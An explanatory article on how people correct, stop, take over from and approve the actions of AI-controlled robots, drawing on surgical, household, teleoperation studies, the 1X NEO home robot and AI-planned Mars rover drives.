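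To train the system, two research assistants recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig organs. Some of these began with the instruments in the wrong place, as if an error had just happened, and showed how to recover. The lower model learned from these recordings how to move in response to a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me."

SRT-H then completed all 17 steps on each of eight organs it had not seen before. It paused for people to load clips and change tools, and it was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon. Eight organs are too few to show that it is reliable, because a robot that failed three operations in ten would still complete eight in a row about 6% of the time ($0.7^8 \approx 0.06$). The organs also didn't bleed or move with breathing, as a living patient's would.

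The upper model chose the right next step 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction, out of 18 kinds of movement, only 70% of the time. A wrong pick isn't always harmful, since the model can try again three seconds later, but a surgeon's verbal instructions could help most with this choice. Krieger told Science Friday that the surgeon could always stop the robot and finish by hand, and that none of the eight operations needed an intervention. The 100% success rate therefore measures how well the robot corrected itself, and how well it follows a surgeon who disagrees with it remains untested in these operations.

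### How a spoken correction becomes training data

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that shares two authors with SRT-H, measured human corrections. Its two-armed robot had three household jobs: packing a pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small plastic bag, scooping ingredients into a bag of trail mix, and wiping sticky sweets off a plate. The people who corrected the robot had no background in computer science or robotics.

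The rule for an override is short:

$$a_t \sim \begin{cases} \pi_L(a_t \mid o_t,\, l^{\text{user}}) & \text{if a person intervenes} \\ \pi_L(a_t \mid o_t,\, l^{H}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_L$ is the lower model, $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$, and $a_t$ is the movement it makes. Only the instruction changes, from the upper model's ($l^H$) to the person's ($l^{\text{user}}$). The person first says "stop" or "pardon", then gives the correction.

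The system saves each correction with the camera images from that moment and from the two seconds before it, because people take time to react. The researchers then retrain the upper model on these examples and leave the lower model unchanged. The upper model rarely issued corrections before retraining, but afterwards it issued instructions such as "open the gripper wider" before another attempt at a grasp, or "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag.

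The table gives the results, with 20 trials for each evaluation. The gains are in percentage points and vary by stage of the job.

| Job | Success without corrections, by stage | Gain while a person corrects | Gain after retraining, with nobody correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing one, two, then three items | 65%, 20%, 0% | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Adding one, two, then three ingredients | 55%, 35%, 20% | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
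| Picking up plate and sponge, then cleaning | 85%, 60% | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

Each trial is worth five points, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, the robot kept much of the benefit after people stopped correcting it, which suggests that the same mistake should need fewer spoken corrections over time.

It also lets one person's remark affect later jobs. Suppose the owner in the table-clearing example tells her robot to throw away an empty tablet box. The system saves her sentence with a picture of the closed box, but the picture doesn't show that the box is empty. After retraining, the robot may throw away a full one. Somebody should check the corrections before a robot learns from them, especially when they lead to actions that can't be undone.

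### Letting a model interpret the correction

In *Yell At Your Robot*, the person's words go directly to the lower model, so they have to describe something it can do, such as "move to the left". *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, keeps the two layers but sends the person's words to the upper one, a vision-language model that works out a new instruction for the lower one. The person could then say "that isn't rubbish" without naming a movement. This is closer to how people correct each other, but the upper model can misunderstand the correction.

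Shi and colleagues had already tried GPT-4V, a general-purpose model, as the upper layer. It told the robot to release the sponge while most of the sponge was still outside the bag. GPT-4V is now old, but any model that has learned more about language than about what a particular robot's hands are doing could easily make the same mistake.

*Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) replaces the person with models that decide when a robot needs correcting, choose a skill to fix the problem and check the result. The chosen skills fixed 70% to 77% of the failures that the system had correctly caught. By the paper's calculation, three independent attempts would raise this to between 97.3% and 98.8%, but real attempts are unlikely to be independent. A robot that can't get its gripper under a flat object will probably fail the second and third times for the same reason.

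### When the robot lacks the skill

A person's correction has the same weakness. The robot never packed all three items without help, so a gain of at most 50 points means it succeeded in at most half of the trials with a person correcting it. It could not always do what the person told it to. Shi and colleagues treat the person's instructions as close to the best possible and conclude that further progress has to come from the lower model.

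*Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) tested a robot that moves a surgical camera in response to spoken instructions. An operator gave each of six instructions ten times. The robot always succeeded at focusing, giving an overview and stopping, though a learned stop is no substitute for an emergency stop. It succeeded eight times out of ten each at searching for an instrument's tip and following it, and five times out of ten at leveling the horizon. Repeating an instruction more loudly or clearly would not fix these failures, because the model receives only the current image and keeps no record of where the camera has already pointed, and the scene often gives no clear sign of which way is level.

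The override formula also makes the lower model produce a movement for every sentence, even one unlike anything in its training. If the surgeon says "go behind the artery" and the model has never learned that movement, the arm may move much as it would for a different instruction. A safer design would compare the sentence with the skills the model has learned and keep the arm still if none was close enough.

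Surgeons are most likely to need unusual corrections when a patient's anatomy is unusual. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the pig organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. With such a patient, a surgeon should take over by hand rather than lose time repeatedly rephrasing a correction.

### When the correction comes too late

Corrections take longer to say than "stop". At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the nine words of "Move the left arm a bit to the left" take about 3.6 seconds. The watchful owner needed another 1.7 seconds to notice a problem and decide what to do, so about 5.3 seconds pass before the software has the whole sentence. SRT-H's upper model would have issued at least one new instruction by then.

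Some surgical actions are too brief to correct in words. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a learned model removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits, using an electric cutting tool. The model had control for 14.7 to 34.2 seconds per animal and fired the cutting tool for 3.0 to 4.6 seconds, so a surgeon who began to form a correction when the cutting started would have finished saying it after the cutting ended. In the fourth rabbit, a fixed limit on the arm's joints halted the robot before any command from the model reached tissue, without anyone having to notice or say anything.

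Asking people to say "stop" first, as *Yell At Your Robot* does, is therefore a good idea, because a single word can halt the movement and give the person time to explain. But designers have to be careful about what the word does. In *HATS* (2026), a person works with two assistive arms controlled by an AI agent, and spoken commands take priority over the agent's plan. "Stop" halts both arms, then returns them to their starting positions and deletes the remaining steps. Someone who shouts "stop" because an arm has trapped a hand does not want the arm to start moving again. In surgery, an arm that returned to its starting position while holding tissue could tear it. The command "pause" sounds closer to what people expect "stop" to do.

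SRT-H places clips and cuts tubes unless the surgeon objects. This is reasonable for small adjustments, because the robot or the surgeon can usually make another. But even a quick correction can't undo a cut, so the robot should have to wait for the surgeon's approval before making one. This would add little time, because the robot already pauses while a person swaps the clip applier for the scissors, and the surgeon could check the clips then.

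### When speech is ambiguous

A robot that listens all the time also has to understand how a correction relates to the job in progress. Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, using 484 typed commands to a simulated household robot. The commands included new requests and changes to a plan the robot was already carrying out. Two fairly small language models, gpt-5-mini and Qwen3-4B, had to turn each command into the correct list of actions. The researchers avoided very large models because a robot has to interpret every remark without long delays.

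With ten similar examples to guide them, gpt-5-mini was right 67% of the time and Qwen3-4B 61%. Both did much worse on interruptions:

| When the person gave the command | gpt-5-mini | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| After the robot had finished a plan successfully | 74% | 71% |
| During a plan, after an action had succeeded | 50% | 50% |
| During a plan, after an action had failed | 42% | 30% |

Each of the last two rows is based on fewer than 40 commands. The scoring was also strict, giving no credit to a model that picked up the wrong one of two potatoes. That may be unfair for potatoes, but a robot that confuses two boxes could throw away somebody's medicine.

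Interruptions are hard because the new plan has to account for what the robot has already done. In one example from the data collection, the robot was holding an egg when the user told it to take the egg to the pot instead of the counter. GPT-4.1, an earlier language model, produced a plan with the correct new destination, but the plan began by picking up the egg again.

Giving the language model less to do is part of the remedy. The researchers let it write "continue" where the old plan still applied, and ordinary software filled in the remaining steps. Without this shortcut, gpt-5-mini's accuracy on interruptions after a successful action fell from 50% to 24%. A robot should store the plan itself and use the language model only to generate the change.

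The scores also don't show how well the system does a harder task, recognising whether a remark is a command at all. The system sorts remarks into commands, questions and social talk, but Stoyanchev and colleagues measured accuracy only on commands. The four users had also co-written the paper, and they could interrupt only between actions, when the simulation paused for them. In an operating theatre, "a bit to the left" might be meant for the nurse holding a lamp. Saying a fixed word before each correction would help the robot tell the difference, but it would make corrections even slower.

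The system in the study also displayed its interpretation and asked the user to confirm it before acting. This catches some misunderstandings, and a robot holding an egg can safely wait for confirmation. But the users, who knew the system well, still accepted some wrong interpretations of commands they gave in the middle of a plan.

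## Handing a cleaning robot to a remote operator when it fails

If a robot physically can't do what a person asks, a spoken correction won't help, and someone may have to control the robot directly. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested remote control with two robots that collected rubbish in a mock-up of a home. When an action failed, the language model could call a remote operator, who fixed the problem by controlling the robot and then told the model what had changed.

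One robot, Fetch, has an arm on a wheeled base and picks things up. The other, Kachaka, carries a clear box on a cart and takes the rubbish to a collection area. The language model, OpenAI's o3, chooses one skill at a time and receives a success or failure result after each one.

### One handover from start to finish

Suppose Fetch drops a bottle on the way to the box.

1. **An action fails.** Fetch looks for the bottle, and its vision software finds nothing in the camera picture that matches.
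2. **The model calls "help".** This is a skill like "pick", except that its input is a request to a person. The model may also try again, and it chooses between the two by its own judgement, without a statistical rule for when to ask. Here it writes that it could not find the bottle and asks the operator to put it in Kachaka's box.
3. **Planning pauses.** The model issues no more steps while the operator has control.
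4. **The operator does the job.** A virtual-reality headset controls Fetch, and a phone app controls Kachaka.
5. **The operator reports back.** The report is an ordinary sentence, for example that Fetch has grasped the bottle and placed it on Kachaka.
6. **The model replans.** It takes the report into account and sends Fetch to the next item.

The model needs the report because it didn't choose the operator's movements and has no record of them. Without the report, it would send Fetch to search for a bottle that is already in the box. The simulated robot had much the same problem when it planned to pick up an egg it was already holding.

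A careless report can leave the model just as wrong. An operator who knocks over a cup while reaching for the bottle may not think to mention it. The robot could look at the table and the box again before replanning, and ask the operator about anything that doesn't match the report.

Hasegawa and colleagues did not test a version in which people helped but reported nothing, so how much the report contributed is unknown. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of replanning from that of the physical help.

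### What the robots collected

Twelve people took part, 11 of them students. Each had 25 minutes under each of three conditions: teleoperating both robots throughout, helping only on request, and leaving the robots to work alone. There were six pieces of rubbish, and the robots had the identity and location of each piece in advance. An item counted only after Kachaka had delivered it.

Half the items, partly filled bottles and empty snack cups, were easy for the robots. The hard items were empty bottles, which tip over, and waste paper, whose irregular shape the vision software may miss.

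| Condition | Mean items collected, out of 6 | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation throughout | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Help on request | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| No human help | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with a person in control all the time, the robots delivered only about one item every nine minutes. Operators collected slightly more items labeled hard than items labeled easy, so the labels describe what is difficult for the software, not necessarily for a person.

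A Friedman test, which compares the same people across several conditions, found a significant difference (p = 0.00054). Teleoperation and help on request each beat full autonomy (p = 0.0058), but the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.25). Teleoperation still collected about two thirds more on average than help on request, and with results this variable, twelve people are too few to tell whether the two methods are equally good. The researchers did not test easy and hard items separately, so those figures are only descriptive.

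The fully autonomous system was easy to beat because it never delivered anything. Fetch kept looking for objects that it couldn't find or had dropped without noticing, and it often got stuck before Kachaka could take anything away. A rule to give up on an item after three attempts might have been enough to get something delivered. The experiment also used a version of o3 from April 2025, and a newer model might detect that it is repeating failed actions. The experiment therefore shows that human help improved this particular system's results, but not that cleaning robots in general need human help.

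All participants did teleoperation first, then help on request, then full autonomy. The order hardly matters for full autonomy, since nobody was at the controls, but it complicates the comparison between the other two. Participants had 30 minutes of practice before the teleoperation test. By the start of the help-on-request test, they had used the controls for another 25 minutes and practised for 10 more, which may have made help on request look better than it was. Tiredness would have had the opposite effect, and participants mentioned eye fatigue from the headset.

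### Whether help on request is less work

Participants also filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about mental and physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The overall score did not differ significantly between the three conditions (p = 0.064). Mental demand, physical demand and effort did, but none differed significantly between teleoperation and help on request. Some participants still said that helping on request was less tiring.

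Other experiments found clearer reductions in workload when people supervised a robot instead of steering it. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), the average workload of 16 people fell significantly, from 32.5 to 18.3 out of 100, when they directed an arm partly with their eyes instead of a joystick. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) reports a fall from 61.7 to 32.9 for ten people drilling with a semi-autonomous robot, but no significance test. The workload of Fetch's operators may have fallen less because the robot called them for the parts of the job that were hardest to do through a headset.

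Hasegawa and colleagues don't report how often the robots requested help or how long people spent at the controls. Those figures would show how much human time the arrangement saves, and saving time is the main reason to prefer it to teleoperation.

### Waiting to be asked

Participants were told not to intervene unless a robot requested help. That made the experiment cleaner, but it would be a bad rule for a home. An owner who saw the bottle roll off the table would have to wait for the model to detect the failure. After a grasp, a vision-language model checks whether Fetch is holding the object, and if that check is wrong, the robot may never request help. Hasegawa and colleagues did not study such errors in detail.

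A request for help also comes only after an action fails, so the table-clearing robot would carry out a bad plan, throwing the medicine away, without calling anyone. Help on request therefore can't replace plan approval.

People who may step in whenever they like don't always choose a good moment. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and guide it once per mission, when they thought it was in difficulty. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, at signs such as the robot stalling or coming close to an obstacle. More experienced people gave it time to recover, although only five participants counted as experienced. Jiang and colleagues conclude that robots need both handovers that people start and handovers that the robot requests. Most owners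 of a household robot would be novices, so some of their takeovers would be unnecessary. That would waste a few minutes, but a missed takeover could mean losing the medicine.

Fetch's operators also had no other work to do. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) tested a more realistic arrangement with 20 people in pairs, one on site and one remote. The robot, a nursing assistant, passed each failure to one of them, who had to pause another task to handle it. The researchers measured the robot's idle time from the request for help until somebody solved the problem. A commercial service would have to measure idle time the same way. It would also have to settle consent and privacy if the operator was a stranger looking into someone's home.

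### How long a takeover takes

*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) reports handover times for a UR5e, a larger arm related to the one at Chulalongkorn University. An experienced operator took 3 to 10 seconds to go from stopping the arm to controlling it by hand, including the time needed to line up the hand controller with the tool.

The owner in the table-clearing example had three seconds to save the medicine, and the 3 to 10 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the problem. Someone who sees a robot making a mistake should therefore stop it first and then take the controls.

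Most research on takeover time concerns drivers of partly automated cars. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Averages also don't show that a few drivers take far longer than the rest. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, which can happen before the driver understands what is going on.

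That understanding is called situation awareness. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* divides it into perceiving the surroundings, comprehending them and predicting what will happen next. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. A car at 100 km/h covers almost 200 metres in that time. Mutzenich (2022) points out that remote operators inevitably have less situation awareness than somebody inside the vehicle.

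Unlike a car, a cleaning robot can usually wait for its operator. If the arm is still and holds nothing dangerous, the operator can spend 20 seconds looking round the room with no harm beyond the delay. A car has to warn its driver early enough, but Liang and colleagues found that warning too early is also bad, partly because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm.

### Mistakes at the controls

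One participant in the rubbish experiment took over to pick up a piece of crumpled paper that the vision software had missed, and put it in Kachaka's box. The participant then made the two robots collide while returning Fetch to its starting posture.

After a collision that detached Kachaka's cart or looked clearly dangerous, the researchers returned both robots to their starting points while the clock kept running. The likely reasons they give for the poor result on hard items include operating errors at the box and a participant's attempt to solve the problem with typed instructions instead of taking the controls.

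Even an experienced operator with a good display can miss a collision. Pagliara and colleagues had their operator tighten a bolt by remote control, as if the robot's powered bolt driver had failed. The operator succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. In the failed trial, the arm hit itself and the operator didn't notice, even though the screen showed the posture of the whole arm. Someone concentrating on the bolt can easily miss what the rest of the arm is doing. The robot should therefore keep checking for collisions during teleoperation and block any movement that would cause one, even if the operator commands it.

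### What the operator needs to see

In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine experts in remote operation to rate 57 items that a screen could display before, during and after a takeover. The experts rated the camera picture, the vehicle's speed, who is in control and the type of control as mostly necessary. The connection's delay mattered more to them once the operator was in control.

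An operator taking over Fetch would need to see at a glance who controls each robot, because Fetch and Kachaka have separate controls. The screen should also show why the robot requested help, what its gripper is holding, how close its arm is to Kachaka and which steps of the plan remain. Otherwise the operator may fix the immediate problem but disrupt the next step, for example by parking Fetch in Kachaka's path.

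More information can also slow an operator down. Wolf and Diermeyer compared a display that always showed everything with one that showed less while the car was driving itself. Their 36 participants finished 16% faster on average with the reduced display. But they all used it second, on the same route, and the two displays were identical while participants were guiding the car, so practice may explain much of the gain.

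Handing control back to the robot also needs a check. Some of the experts described a sequence in which the operator brings the vehicle to a safe state and requests self-driving, and the vehicle resumes only after confirming that it can continue. Fetch could likewise remain under the operator's control until its arm was clear of Kachaka and the operator had sent a report. Software that checks for obstacles could also fold the arm away, so the operator would not have to make the movement that ended in the collision.

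### Keeping one arm in human hands

Another way to avoid a difficult takeover is to keep the person in control throughout. *LLM-Aided Assistive Robot for Single-Operator Bimanual Teleoperation* (Fei, Ma and colleagues, 2025; published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine* in April 2026) describes an assistant for two-armed robots. The person moves one arm with a hand controller and directs the other by voice. A language model turns the spoken command into one of six skills, such as fetching an object or mirroring the first arm. Before the second arm acts, the system must describe the action and wait for the person's approval. Saying "stop" halts the arm immediately.

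The operator follows the job throughout, so they don't have to rebuild situation awareness after a call for help. However, this requires a person from start to finish, whereas Fetch's operator could in principle do something else between calls.

Ten people used the assistant to move a large object in simulation, and they succeeded 62.7% of the time. Fei and colleagues report that this rate is 240.8% higher than when one person drove both arms and 69.9% higher than when two people drove one arm each, which implies success rates of about 18% and 37% for the alternatives. The differences in success rate were significant, but the differences in completion time were not (p = 0.117). Participants also reported less workload with the assistant on every part of the NASA-TLX.

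Having a second arm that can carry out skills by itself seems to matter more than being able to talk to it freely. A version that understood only fixed commands, such as "robot follow now", succeeded 52% of the time, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from the language model. However, people using fixed commands needed 3.2 times as many attempts to make themselves understood.

An earlier article on the system, *Large language model-driven natural language interaction control framework for single-operator bimanual teleoperation* (2025), reports that 85% of participants found the voice control natural and highly effective. With ten participants, a single yes-or-no question cannot produce 85%, so the figure presumably combines several ratings. The participants were engineering and computing students and staff, who may be more patient with such a system than most people.

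The system's main weakness was speech recognition, which fell from 94% in quiet to 71% in 75-decibel noise and sometimes confused "follow" with "fetch". Asking for confirmation of ambiguous commands cut critical errors by 67%.

The trials on two real UR3e arms are harder to interpret. The assistant succeeded in moving a box in nine of ten trials, compared with six for one person driving both arms and four for two people, although two people had done better than one in simulation. The abstract reports 90% success for both boxes and soft bottles, but the text gives 80% for object handling overall. With ten trials, each success or failure changes the result by ten percentage points.

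## Remote operators in the home: the 1X NEO

The operators in the rubbish experiment worked in a mock-up of a home. 1X, an American robot company with Norwegian roots, plans to have its employees do similar work in customers' homes. In October 2025 it began taking orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid that is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. If NEO can't do a chore by itself, its owner can book a remote operator, whom 1X calls an Expert.

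### What NEO can do alone

NEO converses using a built-in language model and does chores using another model, Redwood, which also takes in images. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), lists opening doors, fetching items and turning off lights as tasks NEO can do from the first day. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* estimates that any task longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for it.

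1X says on its product page, *NEO*, that the robot "works autonomously by default". But 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that human operators would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. Both statements can be true, because the default is only the mode NEO starts in, and it may not finish much work in that mode.

Fortune (2025) reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a 2026 Czech article, describes what seems to be the same test. With an operator in control, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

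In January 2026, 1X introduced a model to take over some of the operators' work. It generates a short video of how the job should look and then converts the video into movements. SMARTmania reports that the model needs 12 seconds of computing for every 5 seconds of movement. If NEO stands still during the computing, a job with one minute of movement takes about 3.4 minutes. The owner could approve the video as a plan, although she might have to approve twelve clips for each minute of movement.

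It is still unclear from 1X's demonstrations since then how much NEO can do alone. When the company demonstrated new hands in July, engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely, according to a Wired interview cited in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026).

Deliveries to customers also seem not to have started. 1X took 10,000 orders in five days, each with a refundable $200 deposit. In April, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) announced that the first robots were going to employees' homes, and that some customers would get theirs in 2026 and others later. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*, from around July, still describes the first household deliveries as due this year. Contrary Research's *1X* says that "initial consumer deployments" have started, but this may refer to the employees' homes. As at launch, NEO works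 alone where it can, and an operator takes over by appointment.

### A remote session from start to finish

To start a session, the owner uses an app to choose when an operator may take control and to list the jobs to be done. The operator still cannot connect until she admits them by voice or phone, and AI News reports that every connection needs her active consent. Light rings where NEO's ears would be then change colour to show that a person is in control, though a visitor may not know what the colour means.

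The operator is a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset. Two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head show the home from about an adult's eye level, and the operator can also hear through the robot. 1X promises to blur people in the picture. Blurring does not disguise their voices, and SMARTmania points out that a letter on the table would still be visible.

The owner can also mark rooms that the robot must not enter. The Robot Report describes these as places where NEO will never go, so closing the bathroom to operators also means that NEO never cleans it. A setting that closed a room only during remote sessions would avoid this, though an operator could still look in through an open door.

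AI News reports that the owner can end a session at any time. Neither the launch announcement nor the pre-order terms explain how she does this or what NEO does next. If she ends the session because the operator is about to throw away her medicine, NEO must not return to its chore list and throw the medicine away itself.

Letting people admit a remote operator by voice creates another risk. Jang and colleagues write that NEO can recognise when someone is talking to it, which is different from recognising who is talking. If NEO accepts any voice, a child could let an operator in. NEO should let anyone end a session but let only the owner start one.

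### How firm the promises are

Journalists have watched people drive NEO remotely, so this is the best-documented part of the arrangement. 1X's order page, *NEO*, also lists scheduled sessions and lights that show the robot's status. The evidence for the blurring, the closed rooms and the need for consent each time is mainly what 1X has told customers and reporters.

The legal documents published at the launch don't make these promises binding. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) was written for visitors to its website and doesn't mention the robot's video or its operators. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) call the product information on the site "no more than a general illustration" and rule out treating it as a warranty. Buyers will have to accept separate terms of sale when they pay for the robot, and those may be stricter or looser.

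An outside tester could check the blurring fairly easily by taking the operator's place and seeing whether it still works when someone appears in a mirror or from behind a door. The consent rule would be harder to test, because the tester would have to try to connect without permission, including from inside 1X.

### When the owner and the operator disagree

During a session, the owner and the remote operator can each have good reason to overrule the other. The owner can see what is behind the robot and is the one it might hurt, while the operator has a closer view of what its hands are doing. The launch announcement and the pre-order terms don't specify whose command takes priority, so the table includes some suggested rules.

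| Situation | What NEO should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The owner says "stop" and the operator keeps driving | Halt at once | It may be about to hit her |
| The operator stops and the owner says "carry on" | Stay still until the operator agrees or she ends the session | The operator may have seen a child at its feet |
| They disagree about where to put something | Follow the owner, if it is safe | It is her property |
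| The connection fails | Halt and wait | Nobody can see whether it is safe to continue |
| A guest says "stop" while the owner is out | Halt | The guest is the one in danger |

As with a spoken stop on a robot arm, anyone should be able to stop NEO, and it should stay stopped as long as anyone else objects to restarting it.

The owner's stop has to work on the robot itself, because a stop that only signals the operator depends on the operator's reactions and the connection. Suppose sound and commands each take half a second to arrive, and the operator needs one second to react. NEO would then keep moving for two seconds after the owner shouts. At its listed walking speed of 1.4 m/s, it would cover 2.8 m, enough to cross a small kitchen.

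1X advertises NEO as a robot that does the chores while its owner is away. If the owner books an operator for that time, the operator may be the only person who can stop the robot quickly. The owner can also drive NEO from anywhere with the app and a headset. If her partner is at home with the robot while she is driving it, the partner should be able to stop it, even though she owns it.

An operator could prevent some of the model's mistakes, for example by reading the medicine box. But the operator would not know whether the owner still needed the tablets, so the safest choice would be to leave the box on the table and ask her.

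### Who pays if something breaks

The pre-order terms limit 1X's liability to the $200 deposit and exclude indirect losses. They apply only to the pre-order, so who pays if NEO floods a kitchen a year later will depend on the terms of sale and the law.

Who pays for damage will depend largely on who was controlling NEO. An employer is usually liable for an employee's carelessness at work, so 1X would most likely have to pay for an operator's mistake. If the robot's own model caused the damage, the claim would more likely be about a defective product. An owner who damaged her own property while controlling NEO would probably have to pay for it herself.

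Responsibility is harder to assign when both the operator and NEO contribute to an accident. For example, an operator might leave a glass at the edge of a table and disconnect, and NEO might then bump the table while working alone. Assigning responsibility would require a record of every change of control, command and stop. Video would be the best evidence, but an owner who cares about privacy wants 1X to delete it. A log without pictures would at least show whether the operator or NEO was in control when the glass fell.

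### The case against letting a stranger in

Defenders of remote operators compare them to housekeepers and plumbers, whom people already let into their homes. Unlike a plumber, however, a remote operator can watch a homeowner without being seen. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* also raises the worry that a hacker could use the robot's hands to ransack a home. Børnich has acknowledged that a security breach is always possible.

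The pictures can be used in ways that people did not consent to. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed testers' homes to train AI. Gig workers in Venezuela who labelled the pictures shared some of them, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social media groups. The testers had agreed to the data collection, and both iRobot and the labelling company said the sharing broke their contracts, SMARTmania reports.

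1X says that NEO needs data from homes to improve, and that owners control how much they share. At the launch, Ynetnews' *NEO* reported that buyers had to agree to let workers see into their homes. 1X's FAQ, as quoted by TechRadar, says that the company does not sell the data or use it to build profiles of owners, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. These accounts are consistent, because the opt-out only limits what 1X does with the data afterwards. An operator still has to see a kitchen to clean it, so owners who want nobody looking in have to do without remote sessions, and for now NEO probably can't do most of the harder chores for them.

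Kyle Vogt, who is developing a home robot at The Bot Company, thinks people may accept remote operators in their homes. The Robot Report cites his comparison with Airbnb and Uber, which became popular despite early privacy concerns. Vogt has a commercial interest in being right, as does Plus One Robotics, the vendor that commissioned a survey on monitored robots. Neither his comparison nor the survey can show how people will feel after living with NEO for a year.

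### How much of the work is human

Critics also object that remote operators make a robot look more capable than it is. According to TecnoAndroid's *Neo, il robot domestico, ecco cosa fa davvero*, the programmer John Carmack said that systems like NEO are better described as remotely guided household services until they are truly independent. Sandoval (2026) also raises the issue of the hidden people behind such machines in *What The Rise Of Home Humanoid Robots Means For Privacy*.

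1X is more open about using remote operators than some of its competitors. When Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in October 2024, people controlled part of what they did, and Elon Musk didn't mention it on stage. 1X advertises its operators as a feature, and the lights on NEO's head should show when one is connected. But an owner who was out while NEO cleaned the kitchen cannot tell how much of the work it did itself. 1X could publish the operator time needed per hour of chores, so that buyers could check whether it is falling as the company promises.

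1X also has a financial reason to reduce remote operation. If each of the first 10,000 robots needed an hour of help a day, 1X would need 1,250 operators working eight-hour shifts every day. At an assumed $20 an hour, that help would cost $600 per robot over a 30-day month, more than the $499 monthly subscription. This makes it believable that 1X wants NEO to become independent, but it does not show that the software will be good enough. 1X could also cut costs by rationing sessions or by hiring operators in countries with lower wages, which would break its assurance that operators work in the United States.

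Minerva's Roger (2026), built for bomb disposal, keeps a person involved for a different reason. It is designed to leave tasks that need judgement to a trained specialist, so better software would not by itself be a reason to remove that person. The specialist is also an expert in bomb disposal, whereas NEO's operator may drive the robot well but knows less about the home than its owner does. For NEO, most of the decisions worth leaving to a person are therefore the owner's, such as what to throw away and which rooms to enter, even if the robot eventually needs no operator to move its arms.

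## Approving every drive on Mars

NEO's owner can tell it to stop, and a remote operator can steer it from another city. Signals take too long to reach Mars for either control to work there, so engineers approve each drive before it starts. In December 2025 they approved two drives that a language model had planned.

Perseverance is a car-sized NASA rover that has explored Mars since February 2021. It drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December, following routes from Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which operates the rover for NASA, describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

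### From orbital images to wheel tracks

Human drivers normally plan a route by placing waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart, where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Claude placed the waypoints for these two drives. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then used images from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars, and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a route out of ten-metre segments, criticised its own work, revised the waypoints and wrote the result in Rover Markup Language, a command language developed for Mars rovers.

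The engineers ran these commands through a simulation of the rover that checks more than 500,000 variables. JPL says they did this to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's software. Anthropic says the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards on the way. The engineers then reviewed the route, made minor changes and sent it to Mars through NASA's network of large antennas.

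During the drives, the rover's own software chose the exact path between waypoints, so the engineers had approved a route but not every movement the rover made.

### Why a stop would arrive too late

Anthropic puts the distance to Mars at 362 million km, which a radio signal covers in about 20 minutes. A picture of a sand trap would reach Earth 20 minutes after the rover took it, and a stop command would need another 20 minutes to get back. The second drive took two and a half hours, an average of about 98 m an hour. Even if an engineer reacted instantly, the rover would travel another

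$$98\ \text{m/h} \times \tfrac{40}{60}\ \text{h} \approx 66\ \text{m}$$

before the command arrived. The one-way delay varies between roughly 4 and 24 minutes as the planets move, according to Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*. At 4 minutes, the rover would still go about 13 m. Teleoperation is just as impractical, because an operator would wait at least 8 minutes to see the effect of each movement.

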